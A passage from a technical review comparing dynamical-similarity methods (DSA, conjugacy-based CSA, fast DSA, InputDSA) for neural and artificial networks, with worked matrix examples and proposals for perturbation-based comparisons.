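where h is continuous, matches states one to one and has a continuous inverse. Running the first system for a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling first and then running the second. If x* is a fixed point of f, then h(x*) is a fixed point of g. Cycles, attractors and basins carry over in the same way. The rotations by 30° and 60° are not conjugate, because their states take different numbers of steps to return.

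Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that DSA's search over orthogonal matrices does not match this criterion, and show that an orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

Two small matrices show why it is not necessary:

A = [0.9, 0; 0, 0.5] and B = [0.9, −0.4; 0, 0.5]

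The relabelling h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂) turns the first system into the second. Its matrix is P = [1, 1; 0, 1], and PAP⁻¹ = B. No orthogonal matrix can do the same, because A is symmetric and stays symmetric after any orthogonal change of coordinates, while B isn't symmetric. The smallest distance DSA can find between A and B is 0.31, but A is only 0.2 from diag(1.1, 0.5), in which the first value grows without limit instead of decaying. DSA thus places the conjugate pair further apart than a stable system and an unstable one.

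This example treats the matrices as given, but the full DSA procedure would often avoid the error. If the second system's recorded states are the relabelled states of the first, scaling both to equal variance turns any invertible linear relabelling into an orthogonal one. This scaling does not generally work for relabellings that bend the state space, which Godara and colleagues focus on in their tests.

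Godara and colleagues use *Bernoulli shifts* to show that an orthogonal alignment isn't sufficient for conjugacy. A state in the first system is a sequence of 0s and 1s that extends forever in both directions, and each step shifts the sequence by one place. The second system is the same but uses three symbols. Their Koopman operators match exactly under the infinite-dimensional counterpart of an orthogonal transformation. But the first system has two fixed points, the sequences that repeat one symbol forever, and the second has three. Since a conjugacy preserves the number of fixed points, the systems can't be conjugate.

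The match exists because the alignment acts on functions of the state and need not come from any relabelling of the states. For instance, an orthogonal transformation can swap the constant function with a multiple of the function x. Relabelling the states can't do this, because it leaves a constant function unchanged.

Ostrow and colleagues mention another option for researchers who only want to detect conjugacy: letting C be any invertible matrix. This correctly gives a distance of zero for the two matrices above, but in other cases it understates the difference. The matrix [1, 0; 0, 1] keeps two values forever, while [1, 1; 0, 1] adds the second value to the first at every step. Shrinking the scale of the first coordinate makes the added amount arbitrarily small, so the distance between a perfect memory and a drifting one can come arbitrarily close to zero.

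Conjugacy is sometimes the wrong standard for a memory, because it preserves the number and arrangement of attractors but not the speed at which the state approaches them. For example, the rules x → 0.5x and x → 0.9x are conjugate, through a relabelling that raises the magnitude of x to a fixed power and keeps its sign, but their memories last about 1.4 and 9.5 steps. A test for conjugacy therefore can't establish whether a slow manifold lasts long enough for a task.

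### Searching only for real relabellings

The alternative that Godara and colleagues propose is *conjugacy-based similarity analysis* (CSA). The researcher first chooses a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ is one or more adjustable numbers. For each candidate, CSA calculates the matrix P_θ that describes how the relabelling transforms the measured functions of the state. If F and G are the fitted matrices of the two systems, the score is

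d = min over θ of ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

Unlike C in DSA, P_θ always comes from an actual relabelling. For the matrices A and B above, suppose the candidate relabellings are h_θ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + θx₂, x₂). The numerator is then 0.4|1 − θ|, and the score reaches zero at θ = 1, the correct relabelling. If the candidates are all rotations instead, the score never falls below 0.22, and CSA misses the match, as DSA does.

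The main tests used the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), a one-variable rule that settles at a fixed point for some values of k and is chaotic for others. Godara and colleagues took the maps for ten values of k from 2 to 4 and calculated the distance between each pair. They then described one member of each pair differently, without changing its dynamics, and recalculated the distances. A measure of conjugacy should give the same pattern both times.

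In the first test, they bent the state space with h_θ(x) = x + θ sin(πx). As they increased θ to 0.3, the correlation between the old and new DSA distances fell below 0.5. For CSA, the correlation stayed close to 1, and CSA also recovered θ. In the second test, they described one system with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. CSA had a correlation of 0.977 and a normalised error of 0.212, compared with 0.671 and 0.741 for DSA.

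A third test used delay embedding, as DSA normally does, on a simple contraction towards 0.5. Bending the state space raised the DSA distance, adjusted for the number of dimensions, from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08. Some of this gap may arise because this test's version of DSA left the delay coordinates with their original variances, whereas Ostrow and colleagues scale them to equal variance.

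CSA also had a large advantage in every test, because its family of candidate relabellings included the true one. Godara and colleagues did this to isolate the mathematical problem, and they don't present CSA as a finished tool. In the delay-embedding test, CSA also used the known update rules to calculate what would follow from any chosen state. Researchers don't have such rules for a brain, or know in advance how one animal's neural states correspond to another's.

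A more flexible family, such as an invertible neural network, would be more likely to include the true relabelling, but it could also make different systems look alike. For example, diag(0.9, 0.5) has a stable fixed point, while diag(0.9, 1.1) has a saddle. The invertible relabelling h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.01x₂) gives a score of only 0.006 because it almost erases the coordinate in which the two systems differ. A researcher using a broad family would have to limit how much a relabelling may squeeze the state space.

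*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) reduces the time needed to compute DSA. A single comparison originally took from 30 seconds to a few minutes on a graphics processor. At 30 seconds each, the 28,680 pairs among 240 networks would take about ten days. Fast DSA offers three faster ways to search for C. It also sets the number of coordinates r automatically, using a statistical threshold to separate signal from noise. This removes one source of arbitrary results, since too many coordinates add spurious modes and too few discard real ones. But fast DSA minimises the same distance over orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices, so the objections of Godara and colleagues still apply.

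### Separating the circuit from its input

DSA also treats each system as if it received no input. As the second section showed, a fast circuit with a slow input can produce the same statistics as a slow circuit with a fast input, so DSA would find no difference between them. DSA can also mistake similar circuits for different ones when their inputs differ.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extend the method to recordings that include the input u. They fit

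x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t

where A now describes the circuit's own dynamics and B describes how the input enters. For the fast circuit with a slow input, regressing the circuit's state on both its previous value and the input would recover the circuit's own λ directly. To compare two systems, the method lines up their *controllability matrices*:

K = (B, AB, A²B, …)

The columns of each K matrix show an input's effect immediately, one step later, two steps later and so on. The researchers find the rotation that best aligns the two matrices and use it to compute one distance between the circuits' dynamics and another between the effects of their inputs. Unrecorded neurons can pass on the input with a delay and bias the estimate of B, so the researchers also use a fitting method that allows for hidden states.

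Huang and Rajan (2026) describe the method and report tests on simulated 20-dimensional systems with only two visible dimensions. Some systems shared their internal dynamics and others shared their input effects. The fit with hidden states separated these two kinds of similarity better than the simpler fits did. Huang and Rajan also trained 15 simulated flies to follow an odour to its source, and compared the five best with the five worst. The two groups differed clearly in input effects but not significantly in internal dynamics. With five networks per group, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

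In recordings from rats that judged which side had produced more clicks, the dynamics changed when the animals committed to a choice. Afterwards, the eigenvalues of A indicated longer-lasting internal activity, and the clicks had less effect. Both changes would be expected if the circuit settled into an attractor that held the decision. But the clicks were the model's only input, and a steady signal from another brain area could have caused the same changes. The ambiguity therefore remains for any input that the researcher does not record.

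The fit is also harder when a network's output affects its next input. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) studies networks that act in simulated environments and counts each network's previous action as part of its input. If the entire input followed from the state by a fixed linear rule, u = Gx, regression could recover only the sum A + BG. Separating A from B requires some independent variation in the input, from the environment or from randomness in the actions.

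### The same dynamics with a different readout

Even a perfect comparison of dynamics would not show whether the readout uses the state. The two-unit line attractor and the earlier impostor, which takes its output from a third unit, contain the same line. If the researcher compares only the two units that form the line, the DSA distance is zero and the identity map is a valid conjugacy. Adding the output to the recordings doesn't help, because both systems produce the same output on ordinary trials.

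Guilhot and colleagues applied DSA to Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a state from step to step. After training, the internal dynamics of most of these networks still resembled those of untrained ones, which can't do the task. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that training mostly changed the layers that read the state, though they describe the analysis as exploratory. If they are right, networks with similar dynamics can perform very differently, because a network's performance depends on how it uses the state.

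Comparing dynamics can therefore strengthen the case that two systems share an attractor, which makes it relevant to claims (a) and (b) from the first section. To address claim (e), that later computation uses the state, the comparison must include how the output changes when the state changes.

### Adding pushes to the comparison

Pushes can add information about unvisited states as well as about the output. As the previous section showed, two systems can match exactly in one basin and differ in another. No measure based on recordings from the matching basin can detect the difference, but pushing both systems across that basin's boundary can reveal it.

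InputDSA already has a natural place for such pushes. If the researcher records the stimulation as an input, the columns of K are the predicted displacements immediately after a push, one step later and so on. With readout weights w and a push b, the predicted changes in output are

w · b, w · Ab, w · A²b, …

These numbers do not depend on the coordinates, so they can be compared without searching for C. For A = diag(0.9, 0.5), a push of (1, 1) and readout weights of (1, 1) give changes of 2, 1.4 and 1.06. In the conjugate system B, the push becomes (2, 1) and the readout weights become (1, 0). The changes are the same, although the DSA distance between A and B is 0.31.

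To compare two networks, a researcher could fit the alignment between them on unperturbed trials and then fix it. The researcher would then push the first network off and along its manifold, use the alignment to find the corresponding pushes in the second, and run an unperturbed twin of each perturbed run. One score would measure how much the networks' state displacements differ over time, and another how much their output changes differ. For the line attractor and the impostor with a separate output, the states would respond identically, and only the output score would show that the impostor's line is unused.

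The alignment has to stay fixed because refitting it to the pushed trials could hide a real difference between the networks. The researcher also needs to check that each push leads to a state that the pushed network normally visits. Even an alignment that fits average activity well can map a natural state of one network to an unnatural state of the other, where the push might activate a dormant pathway.

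Researchers have tried parts of this procedure. Ostrow and colleagues used the noise in their simulated networks as small, untargeted pushes. The work on fitted models described earlier went further by including stimulation in the training data or predicting the effects of optogenetic perturbations not used in training. Huang and Rajan propose, as future work, using InputDSA with optogenetic or electrical stimulation to check models against biological circuits. They call this a much more stringent test than comparing internal dynamics alone. The published tests of DSA and CSA by Ostrow, Guilhot, Godara and their colleagues did not combine matched pushes along and off a manifold with a separate score for the output. Pairs of simulated networks that differ only in their readout would be a good place to start, because the researcher would know in advance which network uses its attractor.
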